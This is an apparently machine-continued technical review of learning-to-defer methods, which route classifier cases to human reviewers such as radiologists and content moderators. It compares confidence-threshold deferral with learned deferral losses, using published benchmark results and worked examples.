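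All of these designs learn from cases that have both a correct answer and the reviewer's own decision, and the two should come from different sources. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of chest X-rays, where the correct answer could be the consensus of three or more radiologists and the reviewer's decision comes from one radiologist outside that group. If a hospital used the reviewer's own reading as the correct answer, she would seem to be right every time, and learned deferral would become the same as deferring on model confidence alone.

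### Comparing two estimates

Raghu and colleagues proposed this design in 2019. It has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on labelled cases in the ordinary way, without regard to the reviewer.
2. For each case the reviewer has decided, record 1 if her decision matches the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Train a second model to predict that number from x. Its output is an estimate of h(x).
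4. Defer a new case if the estimate of h(x) is higher than the classifier's confidence, or higher by more than c if reviews have a cost.

The system defers on a dialect post because 0.95 is higher than 0.65, but keeps a slang post because 0.50 is lower. Both training steps are ordinary prediction tasks, so developers can use standard tools. Mozannar and Sontag note that the method is consistent, meaning it reaches the optimal rule given flexible enough models and unlimited data.

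With limited data, an error in the estimated accuracy of either the classifier or the moderator can lead the system to assign posts to the wrong one. If the classifier is overconfident and reports 0.97 on dialect posts that it gets right 65% of the time, the system keeps them all instead of sending them to the moderator, even if its estimate of the moderator's accuracy is perfect.

### Predicting the difference directly

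The second design avoids this problem by looking at how often the classifier was actually right. Developers train the classifier first and then leave it unchanged. They take new cases that the reviewer has also decided, and give each one the target

z = (1 if the reviewer is right, otherwise 0) − (1 if the classifier is right, otherwise 0).

The target z is 1 if only the reviewer is right, −1 if only the classifier is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. A small model g learns to predict z from the input x by minimising the squared error (z − g(x))². The best prediction under squared error is the average, and the average of z for a given x is h(x) − a(x), the reviewer's probability of being right minus the classifier's. This difference is the gain from a review. The system defers when g(x) is above the review cost c, so a change in that cost requires only a new threshold.

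Jitkrittum and colleagues call this target Diff-01. It has to be computed on cases the classifier wasn't trained on. A modern network is right on nearly all of its training data, so using those cases would make the reviewer look less useful than she is. A variant called Diff-Prob replaces right and wrong with the probability that each decision-maker gave to the correct class. It suits cascades, where the second decision-maker is also a neural network, but human reviewers rarely report probabilities.

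The small model's input limits what it can learn. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave the model only the classifier's class probabilities. This worked for their specialist, a network trained mostly on pictures of dogs, because the probabilities show whether an image is likely to contain a dog. It would not work for the moderator, because the classifier gives dialect posts and slang posts the same probabilities, so g would have to give them the same score. To tell them apart, g would need the text itself and probably more training data.

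Soen and colleagues train the deferral model on a slightly different task, predicting from x whether a case is tagged "classifier" or "reviewer". Each case enters the training set twice, once with each tag. The weight of each copy is exp(−loss/γ), where the loss belongs to the decision-maker named on the tag and γ is a setting called the temperature. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and γ = 0.5, a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one a weight of 0.14. The model's score estimates the classifier's share of the total weight.

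With the specialist moderator, the score would be about 0.42 for dialect posts, 0.51 for easy posts and 0.55 for slang posts. The system defers the lowest-scoring cases first until it reaches the desired deferral rate, so it would correctly start with the dialect posts.

Soen and colleagues prove that their method is closely related to Diff-01. With a squared loss and a temperature near zero, their method ranks cases by (h(x) − a(x)) / (h(x) + a(x)), the gain in accuracy divided by the sum of the two accuracies. This can produce a different order from Diff-01. For example, a review that raises accuracy from 0.30 to 0.42 ranks above one that raises it from 0.80 to 0.95, although the second corrects more errors on average.

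### "Defer" as an extra class

Both designs leave the classifier as it is. Mozannar and Sontag instead train one network with an output for each class and an additional output for "defer". A softmax turns all the outputs into shares q that add up to 1. For a case with the correct class y, the loss is

loss = −log q(y) − (1 if the reviewer is right, otherwise 0) × log q(defer).

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it falls as the share of the correct class rises. The second term appears only if the reviewer was right, and it falls as the share of "defer" rises. The system defers a new case if no class has a larger share than "defer".

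At the minimum of this loss, the shares are

q(class k) = P(class k given x) / (1 + h(x))  and  q(defer) = h(x) / (1 + h(x)).

The denominator is the same in both, so comparing the shares amounts to comparing the largest class probability with h(x). That is the optimal rule for free reviews. Suppose a post has a 0.65 probability of being hate speech. The ideal shares are then:

| Post | Hate speech | Allowed | Defer | Decision |
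|---|---|---|---|---|
| dialect, h(x) = 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.49 | defer |
| slang, h(x) = 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.33 | hate speech |

The method needs only one more output unit and a different loss function. A more general version, also by Mozannar and Sontag, allows other penalties, including one for each review.

They also add a setting, α, which multiplies the first term whenever the reviewer is right. A value below 1 makes training put less weight on classifying cases the reviewer gets right, but it also favours deferral. With α = 0.5 and a moderator who is right 95% of the time on both classes, the ideal network would defer even posts on which the classifier is right 98% of the time. Developers therefore have to tune α on validation data.

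### What the later losses repair

Rearranging the formula for q(defer) gives an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy, h(x) = q(defer) / (1 − q(defer)). If a trained network gives "defer" a share of 0.6, this estimate is 1.5, which is not a valid probability. The decision to defer may still be right, but a hospital could not use the estimate to decide whether a review is worth paying for.

Verma and Nalisnick identified this problem in 2022 and proposed a one-vs-all loss. It replaces the shared softmax with separate yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this hate speech?", "Is this allowed?" and "Will the reviewer be right?". Each output has its own loss and always lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate of h(x) is a valid probability.

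However, the class estimates no longer have to add up to 1. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) points out that several of them can be above 0.5 at once while the network is still imperfect. If "hate speech" gets 0.7 and "allowed" gets 0.6, it is unclear whether the 0.7 can fairly be compared with the reviewer's accuracy.

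Mozannar and colleagues address another weakness of the extra-class loss, which is that it penalises the network for not knowing the answer even when it correctly defers. Their loss is

loss = −2 × log [ q(y) + (1 if the reviewer is right, otherwise 0) × q(defer) ].

Suppose the reviewer is right, and the network gives "defer" a share of 0.98 and the correct class a share of 0.01. The extra-class loss is 4.6, almost all of it due to the correct class's low share, while the new loss is 0.02. If the reviewer is wrong, the new loss rises to 9.2 for the same shares. Under the new loss, the network therefore doesn't have to learn to classify the cases it passes to a reliable reviewer, and training can focus on the others.

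This makes the loss realizable consistent. If the permitted family of models contains a classifier and a deferral rule that together make no mistakes, then minimising the loss finds such a pair. Ordinary consistency does not guarantee this for restricted families, because it assumes the network can represent any function. In tests by Mozannar and colleagues on artificial data with a perfect linear solution, the new loss came close to zero error, while the earlier deferral methods did not.

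Mozannar and colleagues prove that, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than guessing, even when a perfect linear pair exists. Their loss is not convex, so training can get stuck in a poor solution, although this did not happen in their experiments with linear models.

The classifier can also become very inaccurate on the cases it defers. Adding an ordinary classification loss on all cases is meant to prevent this by letting the deferred cases contribute to training, but it gives up the guarantee.

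### Two sources of gain

Joint training can help by sending the reviewer the cases she handles well and by letting the classifier concentrate on the cases it keeps. The first benefit always requires data on the reviewer, but SelectiveNet achieves the second without any.

To separate the two, suppose the platform's classifier is too small to learn both dialect and slang well. Ordinary training makes it right on 65% of each. A classifier that concentrates on one type is right on 80% of that type and 45% of the other. It is less accurate on its own, so ordinary training doesn't produce it. Either classifier is right on 98% of the 600 easy posts. The moderator has time for 200 reviews, and a generalist moderator is right on 90% of both types.

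| System | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary classifier, confidence rule | 89.8% | 86.3% |
| ordinary classifier, learned deferral | 89.8% | 90.8% |
| concentrates on slang, defers dialect | 92.8% | 93.8% |
| concentrates on dialect, defers slang | 92.8% | 84.8% |

For the generalist, concentrating adds three points, whichever type the classifier leaves to her. A method like SelectiveNet could achieve this without any record of her decisions. For the specialist, the choice of type makes a difference of nine points. If the classifier leaves slang to the specialist, the result is no better than the ordinary classifier achieves without a reviewer. Choosing the right type therefore requires data on the reviewer.

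Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the same point with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only separate classes with a straight line. The reviewer is perfect on the larger group. A line fitted to all the cases separates the classes badly in both groups, but one fitted only to the smaller group works well there. The best system therefore sends the larger group to the reviewer and fits the classifier to the smaller one, even though ordinary training would give the larger group more weight.

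Charusaie and colleagues analysed how much this concentration can add. They compared joint training with staged training, in which developers train the classifier first and the deferral rule afterwards. They measured the flexibility of a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases to which the family can assign two labels in every possible combination. Let d_C be this number for the classifier and d_R for the deferral rule. For the best-chosen families with these dimensions, the largest loss from staged training over all possible data and reviewers lies between

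1 / (d_C + 1)  and  d_R / d_C.

With d_C = 1,000 and d_R = 10, the worst-case loss from staged training is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The loss shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible, because a large network can learn both dialect and slang. The system still needs a deferral rule because the reviewer may be better on some cases, but developers can train the classifier without knowing who she is.

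Their experiment used small photographs in ten classes and a simulated reviewer who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. Here too, the advantage of joint training fell as they made the classifier larger. Hospitals and platforms that use a large pretrained network may therefore gain little from retraining it around a particular reviewer.

### The number of reviewer decisions

Staged training has another advantage when reviewer decisions are scarce. A hospital may have 100,000 X-rays with known diagnoses, but one radiologist's independent readings of only 1,000. Staged training can use all of the X-rays for the classifier and the 1,000 readings for the deferral rule, while joint training in its basic form uses only the 1,000 X-rays the radiologist read. In experiments by Charusaie and colleagues, staged training did better than joint training when few cases had reviewer decisions.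 Training the classifier on all labelled cases first and then continuing with joint training narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Even a simple pattern like the specialist moderator's takes many decisions to detect, because each decision shows only whether she and the classifier were right, so z can only be −1, 0 or 1. If their errors are independent within each type of post, estimating the gain from a review for each type with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 110 dialect posts and 190 slang posts. These counts assume the posts are already sorted by type, which a deferral model would have to learn to do itself.

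Asking the reviewer about well-chosen cases can reduce the number of decisions needed to learn when she errs. The method of Charusaie and colleagues keeps every model of the reviewer's errors that fits her decisions so far, and asks her about cases on which those models make different predictions. Suppose a radiologist is always right on images below a certain level of blur and always wrong above it. Asking her about an image in the middle of the remaining range each time finds that level to within a thousandth of the scale in ten questions, while random questions would take hundreds.

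The saving depends on this regularity. Charusaie and colleagues prove the saving under the assumptions that some model in the chosen family describes the reviewer's errors exactly, and that a perfect combination of classifier and deferral rule exists. A radiologist who makes occasional random slips violates the first assumption, and the method could discard the correct model after one slip.

### When the reviewer's errors follow no pattern

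If nothing in x predicts when the reviewer will be wrong, the two-estimate design assigns her average accuracy, h₀, to every case. It then becomes the confidence rule with threshold h₀ − c.

This rule uses only one number from the reviewer's records. Diff-01 reaches the same result less directly. Its target also depends on whether the classifier is right, so g(x) learns to estimate h₀ − a(x). This difference grows as a(x) falls, so the system again defers first the cases on which the classifier is least accurate. The small model has then used its data to relearn what the classifier's confidence already showed.

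A weak pattern in the reviewer's accuracy can have the same effect. If she is right 90% of the time on average, and her accuracy varies between cases with a standard deviation of 5 points, the true pattern explains less than 3% of the variance in whether she is right, and the rest is chance. A cautiously fitted model trained on a few hundred decisions will probably predict close to her average accuracy for every case.

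A less cautious model may fit chance patterns in its training data, which can make it worse than a confidence rule. Jitkrittum and colleagues saw this when they trained their dog specialist on all the dog images and 8% of the others, which made its strengths harder to predict. Diff-01 fitted its training data well but did badly on new images, although the deferral model had only two hidden layers, with 64 and 16 units. Soen and colleagues also found that Diff-01 failed badly in one test with a specialist, on images of tissue samples, and suggest overfitting as a possible reason. The reviewers in both studies were neural networks, which can easily decide thousands of cases. Training sets are usually smaller with human reviewers, so overfitting is probably a greater risk.

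Jitkrittum and colleagues also give an upper bound on how far the Diff-01 rule falls short of the optimal rule. If the model family can represent the true gain, the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of cases, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many reviewer decisions. Actual performance may improve faster than the bound.

### Training that ends in deferring almost everything

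Joint training can also fail by leaving nearly all the work to the reviewers. Montreuil and colleagues studied this in systems that can choose among several reviewers. Each reviewer who is right about an image adds a term to the extra-class loss, so an image that six of eight reviewers get right has seven times as much influence on training as it would in an ordinary classifier. Images that most reviewers get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on cases where the choice between classifier and reviewer matters least.

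They tested six losses on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs labelled by people recruited online. They trained a network on other photographs, froze it, and then trained only its final layer either to classify a photograph or to defer to one of 5, 10 or 20 annotators. The table shows the results with 20 annotators for four of the losses and for the classifier alone. The asymmetric softmax is a later variant of the extra-class loss, and the acceptable-set loss rewards the total share given to the correct class and all the correct annotators.

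| Method | Cases the classifier keeps | Accuracy of the whole system | Accuracy of the classifier on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| extra-class loss | 18.3% | 95.1% | 74.2% |
| asymmetric softmax | 0.2% | 94.9% | 47.0% |
| acceptable-set loss | 0% | 94.8% | 4.5% |
| separate outputs | 53.0% | 96.1% | 88.9% |
| classifier alone | 100% | 88.8% | 88.8% |

The model trained with the acceptable-set loss also deferred every image with 5 and 10 annotators. This problem is hard to see from system accuracy because the annotators were right about 95% of the time. The training objective also didn't penalize reviews. If each review counted as a tenth of an error, deferring everything would give a joint error of about 0.15 per image, compared with 0.11 for the classifier alone and 0.09 for the separate outputs.

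Over-deferral also lowers accuracy when reviewers are weaker. In a test on classifying types of forest cover, with five other models as reviewers, a system trained with the extra-class loss deferred about 90% of cases and was 89.9% accurate, compared with 92.9% for a classifier working alone.

These results are weaker evidence about a single human reviewer. With one reviewer, a case can have at most twice its usual influence on training. Many of the "human" decisions may also be artificial, because an annotator could qualify with 200 labelled images out of 10,000, and Montreuil and colleagues filled in the missing decisions with predictions based on class frequencies.

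Their remedy, listed in the table as separate outputs, uses an ordinary softmax for the classes and an independent yes-or-no output for each reviewer's chance of being right. The system compares the largest class probability with the highest reviewer estimate. This is close to the two-estimate design of 2019, except that both estimates can share the body of one network. The reviewers' decisions no longer affect the training of the class outputs. This protects the classifier but gives up most of the gain from focusing its training on the cases it keeps.

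## What have direct comparisons of the two approaches found?

These comparisons use the word "confidence" for different methods. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag tested their extra-class loss against a baseline they called "Confidence". That baseline is the two-estimate method, which models the reviewer, so a win over it doesn't show that learned deferral beats a rule based on model confidence alone. Mozannar and colleagues call the same method CompareConfidence and count it among the "confidence-based approaches". They also test the rule that uses model confidence alone, under the name SelectivePrediction. In work on cascades, "confidence-based deferral" means this last rule.

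A like-for-like comparison keeps the classifier, the reviewer's decisions and the deferral rate the same, so that the two rules differ only in which cases they defer. Few experiments do this, because joint training changes the classifier along with the deferral rule, and many papers don't hold the deferral rate fixed across methods.

### Doctors reading retinal photographs

Raghu and colleagues compared real doctors' decisions with those of a network that judged from a retinal photograph whether a patient needed a specialist. They took the correct answer to be the verdict that several doctors reached after discussing the image. Individual doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of the images and the network on about 4%. Dividing the images between the network and the doctors lowered the error rate to about 3.5%.

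Raghu and colleagues tried two ways of ranking the images. One used only m(1 − m), where m is the network's probability that the patient needs a specialist. This is largest at m = 0.5 and shrinks as m approaches 0 or 1, so it sorts the images as a confidence rule would. The other used two small additional networks to predict the doctors' errors and the main network's errors, and sorted the images by the difference. Both rankings beat the doctors alone and the network alone, and the one using predicted errors gained more. Raghu and colleagues do not say which ranking reached 3.5%.

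They also measured what share of the images the network could decide before making its first mistake. It was 35% when they sorted the images by uncertainty and 44% when they used the two error estimates. This share would matter to a hospital that considers a machine's error far worse than a doctor's, because the hospital could automate those images however heavily it penalized machine errors.

The extra nine points may come from better prediction of the network's mistakes rather than from modelling the doctors. The network decides every image in the error-free share, so only its mistakes can end that share. The second ranking included a model trained to predict those mistakes, which could have lengthened the share by itself. A third ranking based only on the predicted network errors would be needed to show what the doctors' records add, but Raghu and colleagues did not test one.

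Their model of the doctors was also indirect. They split each image's grades into two halves and trained the model to predict whether the verdicts from the two halves would differ. Different verdicts are a sign of a hard image, but matching verdicts can both be wrong. Because the grades came from many doctors, the model also could not learn where any one doctor goes wrong.

The 3.5% figure also reflects the extra time that automation frees for the remaining images, which has little to do with the ranking. Suppose the doctors have enough time for one grade per image. If the network grades two thirds of the images, each remaining image can get three grades, with the majority grade used. If each doctor is independently wrong on 10% of these images, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. A clinic where only one doctor reads each deferred image would not get this improvement.

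On another set of photographs, the result reversed, and sorting by uncertainty gave the larger error-free share. These images had no verdict reached through discussion, so half of the doctors' grades served as the correct answer. Raghu and colleagues attribute the reversal to one of their three training runs, in which two early mistakes cut the share from 24% to 10%. Because two photographs can change this measure so much, it is a weak basis for choosing between methods.

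They also tried an ideal ranking, which sorted the images by the true difference between the doctors' and the network's error rates. It gained far more than either practical ranking, and they conclude that better predictions of error would be worth the effort. Better predictions cannot close the whole gap, though, because the ideal ranking uses the correct answers, and nobody can tell exactly who will be right from an image alone.

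### Six learned systems against one threshold

Mozannar and colleagues compared the confidence rule with six learned systems on many more tasks. The table shows the accuracy of classifier and reviewer together, in per cent. The last column gives the best result from the six learned systems on each task, and the six include the two-estimate method. In the first three rows the reviewer is artificial. The COMPAS task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and ImageNet-16H contains photographs with four levels of added noise.

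| Task | Confidence rule | Two estimates | Best learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| artificial data, perfect solution exists | 88.2 | 91.8 | 99.2 |
| artificial data, no perfect solution | 79.7 | 83.6 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10, reviewer knows five classes | 74.7 | 62.1 | 79.5 |
| COMPAS | 67.8 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| hate speech | 92.6 | 92.1 | 92.4 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
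| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 80.9 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |
| chest X-ray, collapsed lung | 97.2 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| chest X-ray, airspace opacity | 89.9 | 90.5 | 91.3 |

With artificial reviewers, the confidence rule was 4.8 to 11 points behind the best learned system. With real human decisions, it had the highest accuracy on four of the nine tasks and was 0.2 to 1.4 points behind on the other five. It averaged 86.6% over those nine tasks, compared with 86.5% for Mozannar and colleagues' own system and 86.2% for the two-estimate method. The other four systems averaged between 83.6% and 86.1%. One of these, the method of Okati and colleagues, was at a disadvantage because it was designed for reviewers who give probabilities.

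The last column also makes learned deferral look better than it is, because the best of six results is usually partly due to luck. Some of the test sets were small. ImageNet-16H has about 1,200 images, and a fifth of them were used for testing, so a difference of 0.7 points is fewer than two images per test. Mozannar and colleagues averaged results over five random splits of the data, which makes the figures more stable, but differences this small are still uncertain.

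On the nine tasks with real decisions in Mozannar and colleagues' table, the two-estimate method did better than the confidence rule on three and worse on six. These results don't support their claim that the two-estimate method outperforms the confidence rule, which is one of two reasons they give for trying it first. The other is that it often does well.

Two details of the set-up help explain the close results. First, the confidence rule also used the reviewer's decisions, but only to set its threshold, which Mozannar and colleagues chose to maximise the accuracy of the whole system on validation data. Second, their own system has a setting, tuned on the same data, that makes it behave like a confidence rule at one end of its range. Where modelling the reviewer didn't help, tuning could make the system behave more like a confidence rule.

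On two more chest X-ray tasks, no method could beat the radiologists, and the learned system deferred every image. If the reviewer is better on practically all cases and deferring carries no penalty, neither rule is needed to select which cases to defer.

### The same comparison at equal deferral rates

Each of these systems chose its own deferral rate, so two equally accurate systems may have needed very different numbers of reviews. Palomba and colleagues instead set target deferral rates from 10% to 90% and measured accuracy at each. They tested five of the same learned systems, plus the asymmetric softmax. Their data include Galaxy Zoo, where about 30 people judged whether each galaxy looked smooth.

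The table shows a learned system's lead over the confidence rule, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the confidence rule was ahead.

| Data set | Learned system | 10% deferred | 20% deferred | 40% deferred | 60% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| artificial | best of six | 5.5 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| artificial | two estimates | 0.0 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10H | best of six | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
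| CIFAR-10H | two estimates | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Galaxy Zoo | best of six | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Galaxy Zoo | two estimates | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| hate speech | best of six | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| hate speech | two estimates | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

The rows for the two-estimate method come closest to a like-for-like comparison. That method and the confidence rule both train an ordinary classifier on all the labelled cases, although in separate runs, so most of the difference in their results comes from the model of the reviewer. On the three real data sets, adding this model improved results by at most one point, and on the hate-speech data it often made them worse.

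When each system runs at its best deferral rate, the confidence rule is within 0.2 points of the best learned system on all three real data sets. On the artificial data it is 7.5 points behind (82.5% against 90.0%). The two-estimate method, which models the reviewer but keeps an ordinary classifier, reaches 85.3%. Modelling the reviewer this way accounts for about 2.8 of the 7.5 points, and the other 4.7 come with joint training. The best jointly trained system also needed fewer reviews. It did best when deferring 60% of cases, compared with 80% for the confidence rule.

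On CIFAR-10H, the learned systems beat the confidence rule by more at high deferral rates. But the confidence rule reached its highest accuracy, 97.7%, when it deferred 20% of the photographs, and fell to 97.0% at 40%. The larger gap therefore matters only to someone who has to send that many cases to humans, perhaps because a regulation requires it.

Galaxy Zoo also shows how a comparison at equal target deferral rates can mislead. At targets of 70%, 80% and 90%, the confidence rule evidently deferred every galaxy, while the learned systems still classified some themselves. The rule's accuracy was 74.3% at all three targets, exactly that of the human judges alone and up to 5.7 points below the best learned system. A large share of the galaxies probably had the same top confidence score, so no threshold could separate them. Breaking the ties at random would have brought the deferral rate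 back to its target.

For chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues also report how much more accurate the radiologists were than the classifier on the deferred images. Multiplying this difference by the target deferral rate gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy each system gained by deferring. By this estimate, the confidence rule stays within about half a point of the best learned system at deferral rates up to 40%, but falls behind by about 1.2 points at 50% and 1.7 points at 60%. These gaps are fairly close to the 1.4 points that Mozannar and colleagues reported for the same finding, airspace opacity, on the same collection of X-rays.

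Joint training could also make the classifier less accurate on these X-rays. Over all images, an ordinary classifier was about 2 points less accurate than the radiologists, while the one trained with the asymmetric softmax loss was 36 points less accurate than them. The same loss had produced the best system on the artificial data.

Palomba and colleagues used one random split of each data set. CIFAR-10H and Galaxy Zoo each had about 2,000 test images, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points is about four images. The safest reading is that the confidence rule and the best learned systems tied on Galaxy Zoo and hate speech at practical deferral rates, and nearly tied on CIFAR-10H. The chest X-rays are the only real data on which the results in both papers suggest an advantage of a point or more for learned deferral, and in the second paper they do so only at high deferral rates.

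### What the artificial reviewers test

The large gaps on artificial data may be due to how Mozannar and colleagues generate the data, rather than to the reviewer being a specialist. A flat boundary divides the cases into two regions. In one, the labels follow a simple rule that a classifier can learn. In the other, both labels are equally likely whatever the value of x, but the reviewer usually knows the right one.

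In one version, the best possible classifier is right on 95% of cases in the learnable region and 50% in the other, while the reviewer is right on 60% and 90%, respectively. The reviewer is a specialist, but her strengths lie where the classifier is weak. A classifier with accurate confidence would report 0.95 in one region and 0.50 in the other, and any threshold between those values would defer the right cases. If the regions are equally large, the joint accuracy would be 92.5%, about the best that any rule achieves on these data.

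The confidence rule failed because both papers used it with a linear classifier, which was too simple. As described earlier, such a classifier is most confident far from its boundary, even where the labels are random. A more flexible classifier should close much of the gap with learned deferral without any records of the reviewer's decisions.

The CIFAR-10 task is a better test of specialisation. Its reviewer, introduced by Mozannar and Sontag, recognises every image from the first k of ten classes and guesses on the rest. With k = 5, she knows aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. If the classifier is split evenly between bird and deer, its confidence is 0.5 and the reviewer is certain to be right, so deferring raises the chance of a correct answer by 50 percentage points. If it is split evenly between cat and dog, its confidence is still 0.5, but the reviewer is certain to be right only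 if the image shows a cat. If it shows a dog, she has a 10% chance. Her overall chance is therefore 55%, and deferring adds only 5 points.

Theory predicts that the confidence rule will do worse than learned deferral with this pattern, and it was 4.8 points behind the best learned system. But modelling the reviewer didn't guarantee an improvement, even though she was a very regular specialist. The two-estimate method reached only 62.1%, 12.6 points below the confidence rule. Another learned system reached 55.0%, the accuracy this reviewer would have if she decided every image, so it probably deferred all of them.

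Jitkrittum and colleagues found a similar division in cascades, where a larger network replaces the human reviewer. Trained deferral rules gained little over the confidence rule when the second network was a generalist. They gained more when it specialized in dogs, when some labels were wrong, and when some classes were rare in the training data. In each of these settings, low confidence is a poor sign that the second network will do better. The exception was the less specialized dog network, where the trained rule overfitted.

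Later work has not removed this risk, as the failure on Soen and colleagues' tissue images showed in 2026. Yu and colleagues' river study from the same year cannot settle the matter because its second model had no information about the reviewer.

### Do the real data follow the predicted patterns?

A single confidence threshold works well if the reviewer's advantage over the classifier is largest where the classifier is least confident and turns negative only once as confidence rises. To check this, the table calculates the advantage for each successive 10% of cases from the accuracies that Palomba and colleagues report. If deferring the least confident 10% raises joint accuracy by 2.8 points, for example, the humans got 28 more of every 100 deferred cases right than the classifier did.

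| Cases, from least confident | CIFAR-10H | Hate speech | Galaxy Zoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| first 10% | 28 | 26 | 11 |
| second 10% | 13 | 15 | 4 |
| third 10% | −3 | 9 | −9 |
| fourth 10% | −4 | −3 | −8 |

On all three data sets, the humans' advantage starts high, falls below zero after two or three steps, and stays negative or close to zero beyond the fourth. On Galaxy Zoo, the humans were much less accurate than the classifier overall (74.3% against 83.9%), but more accurate on the galaxies the classifier was least sure about. So confidence puts the cases in roughly the right order, and a learned rule can only improve on it by distinguishing between cases with the same confidence.

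The way researchers build these data sets probably makes that harder. In the hate speech and Galaxy Zoo data, the correct answer is the majority's verdict, and the "reviewer" is one annotator drawn at random for each case. The reviewer's accuracy on a galaxy is therefore the share of people who voted with the majority. If 27 of 30 people call a galaxy smooth, the reviewer is right 90% of the time, but if only 18 do, that falls to 60%. Classifiers tend to be unsure about the same ambiguous galaxies, so their confidence already predicts a good part of the reviewer's accuracy.

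The number of reviewer decisions available for training may matter too. The confidence rule did best on three of the four ImageNet-16H tasks, where the learned systems had only about 840 training images to learn the reviewer's mistakes from. This fits the expectation that a model of the reviewer does worse when it has few decisions to learn from. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because learned deferral had its clearest advantage on the chest X-rays, with about 3,000 training cases, and almost none on the hate-speech data, with about 17,000. The reviewers' errors on the X-rays may follow a pattern that the model's confidence doesn't capture.

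### How far simulated specialists overstate the benefit

Simulated specialists make far more mistakes than most real reviewers, and this leaves more room for improvement. The earlier bound puts a number on that room. Let μ be the share of all cases that the reviewer gets right. Her accuracy varies most if she is either always right or always wrong on any given case. Even then, the mean distance between her accuracy on a case and her average at the same confidence is at most 2μ(1 − μ). The benefit of modelling her is at most half of that:

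benefit of modelling the reviewer ≤ μ(1 − μ).

The assumptions of the earlier bound still apply.

The simulated reviewer who knows five classes is right on 55% of the photographs, so the limit is about 25 points. The CIFAR-10H annotators are right on 95.8%, which gives a limit of 4.0 points, and the doctors who read the retinal photographs are right on 94.5%, which gives 5.2 points. With a real reviewer, the gain would reach the limit only if all of her mistakes could be predicted from x. The gains measured on CIFAR-10H are between 0.1 and 1 point, well below the 4.0-point limit.

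Simulated reviewers also make the learning problem easier. Their accuracy depends only on an image's class, they never make mistakes on a class they know, and they can label any number of images. The CIFAR-10 experiment had a reviewer decision for each of its 60,000 images. The largest set of real decisions in either paper has 25,000, and most have between 1,000 and 10,000.

The comparisons on real data, by contrast, understate the benefit of learned deferral. Their human decisions come from pools of doctors or annotators, not from one person who reviewed the whole data set, and pooling hides individual strengths. Suppose one radiologist is right on 95% of dense breast images and 75% of fatty ones, and a colleague has the opposite strengths. If each image goes to one of them at random, the pooled decisions are right on 85% of both kinds. A model trained on those decisions would learn no difference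 between the two kinds, although the bound for each radiologist alone is 5 points if the kinds are equally common and equally hard for the classifier. The small gaps on real data therefore show that modelling an average reviewer adds little, but not how much a hospital could gain by modelling one particular radiologist, for whom it would also have far fewer decisions.

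## What happens to each rule when the reviewer changes?

A hospital that models one radiologist has to plan for when a colleague takes her place and when she is tired. These changes don't affect the order in which a confidence rule defers cases, but they do change the best point to stop deferring.

### How far off a threshold can be

The best threshold for an evenly accurate reviewer is h₀ − c, her accuracy minus the review cost. With a review cost of 0.05, a hospital that replaces a radiologist whose accuracy is 0.95 with a locum at 0.85 should lower the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80. If nobody lowers it, the system will still defer images on which the model's confidence is between 0.80 and 0.90, though the model should now classify them itself.

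Each of these images has an expected loss of 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 if the locum reads it and 1 − a(x) if the classifier decides it. Deferring by mistake therefore adds a(x) − 0.80 per image, which is almost nothing at the bottom of the band and at most 0.10 at the top. If the band holds 10% of all images, spread evenly, the joint error rises by 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. When the new reviewer is better than the old one, the system keeps images it should defer, and each mistake again adds at most the difference between the two reviewers' accuracies.

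Small differences in accuracy between reviewers add little error, because the total loss grows with the square of the difference. If the locum is 2 points less accurate than the radiologist, instead of 10, the band is a fifth as wide and the average loss per image in it is a fifth as large, so the joint error rises by only 0.0002.

A hospital with a fixed number of reading hours has even less to adjust. It sends whoever is on duty the 200 images the model is least confident about, and 200 remains the right number unless the new reviewer is so weak that some of those reviews are no longer worth doing.

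A uniform change in the reviewer's accuracy affects learned deferral in the same way. If the new reviewer is ten points less accurate on every case, all the estimated gains from deferring are ten points too high, and raising the cut-off by ten points corrects the rule. A reviewer who makes mistakes on different cases is a bigger problem, because the order in which cases are deferred is also wrong.

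### Replacing the specialist moderator

In the example with 1,000 posts, a rule trained on the first specialist defers only the dialect posts (type B) and leaves the slang posts (type C) to the classifier. The table shows what happens if the platform then changes moderators but not the rule. As before, reviews are free, and the classifier is right on 65% of each of these two types and on 84.8% of all posts.

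| Moderator on duty | Right on B | Right on C | Learned rule (defers B) | Confidence rule (defers B and C) | Best rule for this moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first specialist | 95% | 50% | 90.8% | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| mirror-image specialist | 50% | 95% | 81.8% | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| generalist | 90% | 90% | 89.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| weak moderator | 55% | 55% | 82.8% | 80.8% | 84.8% |

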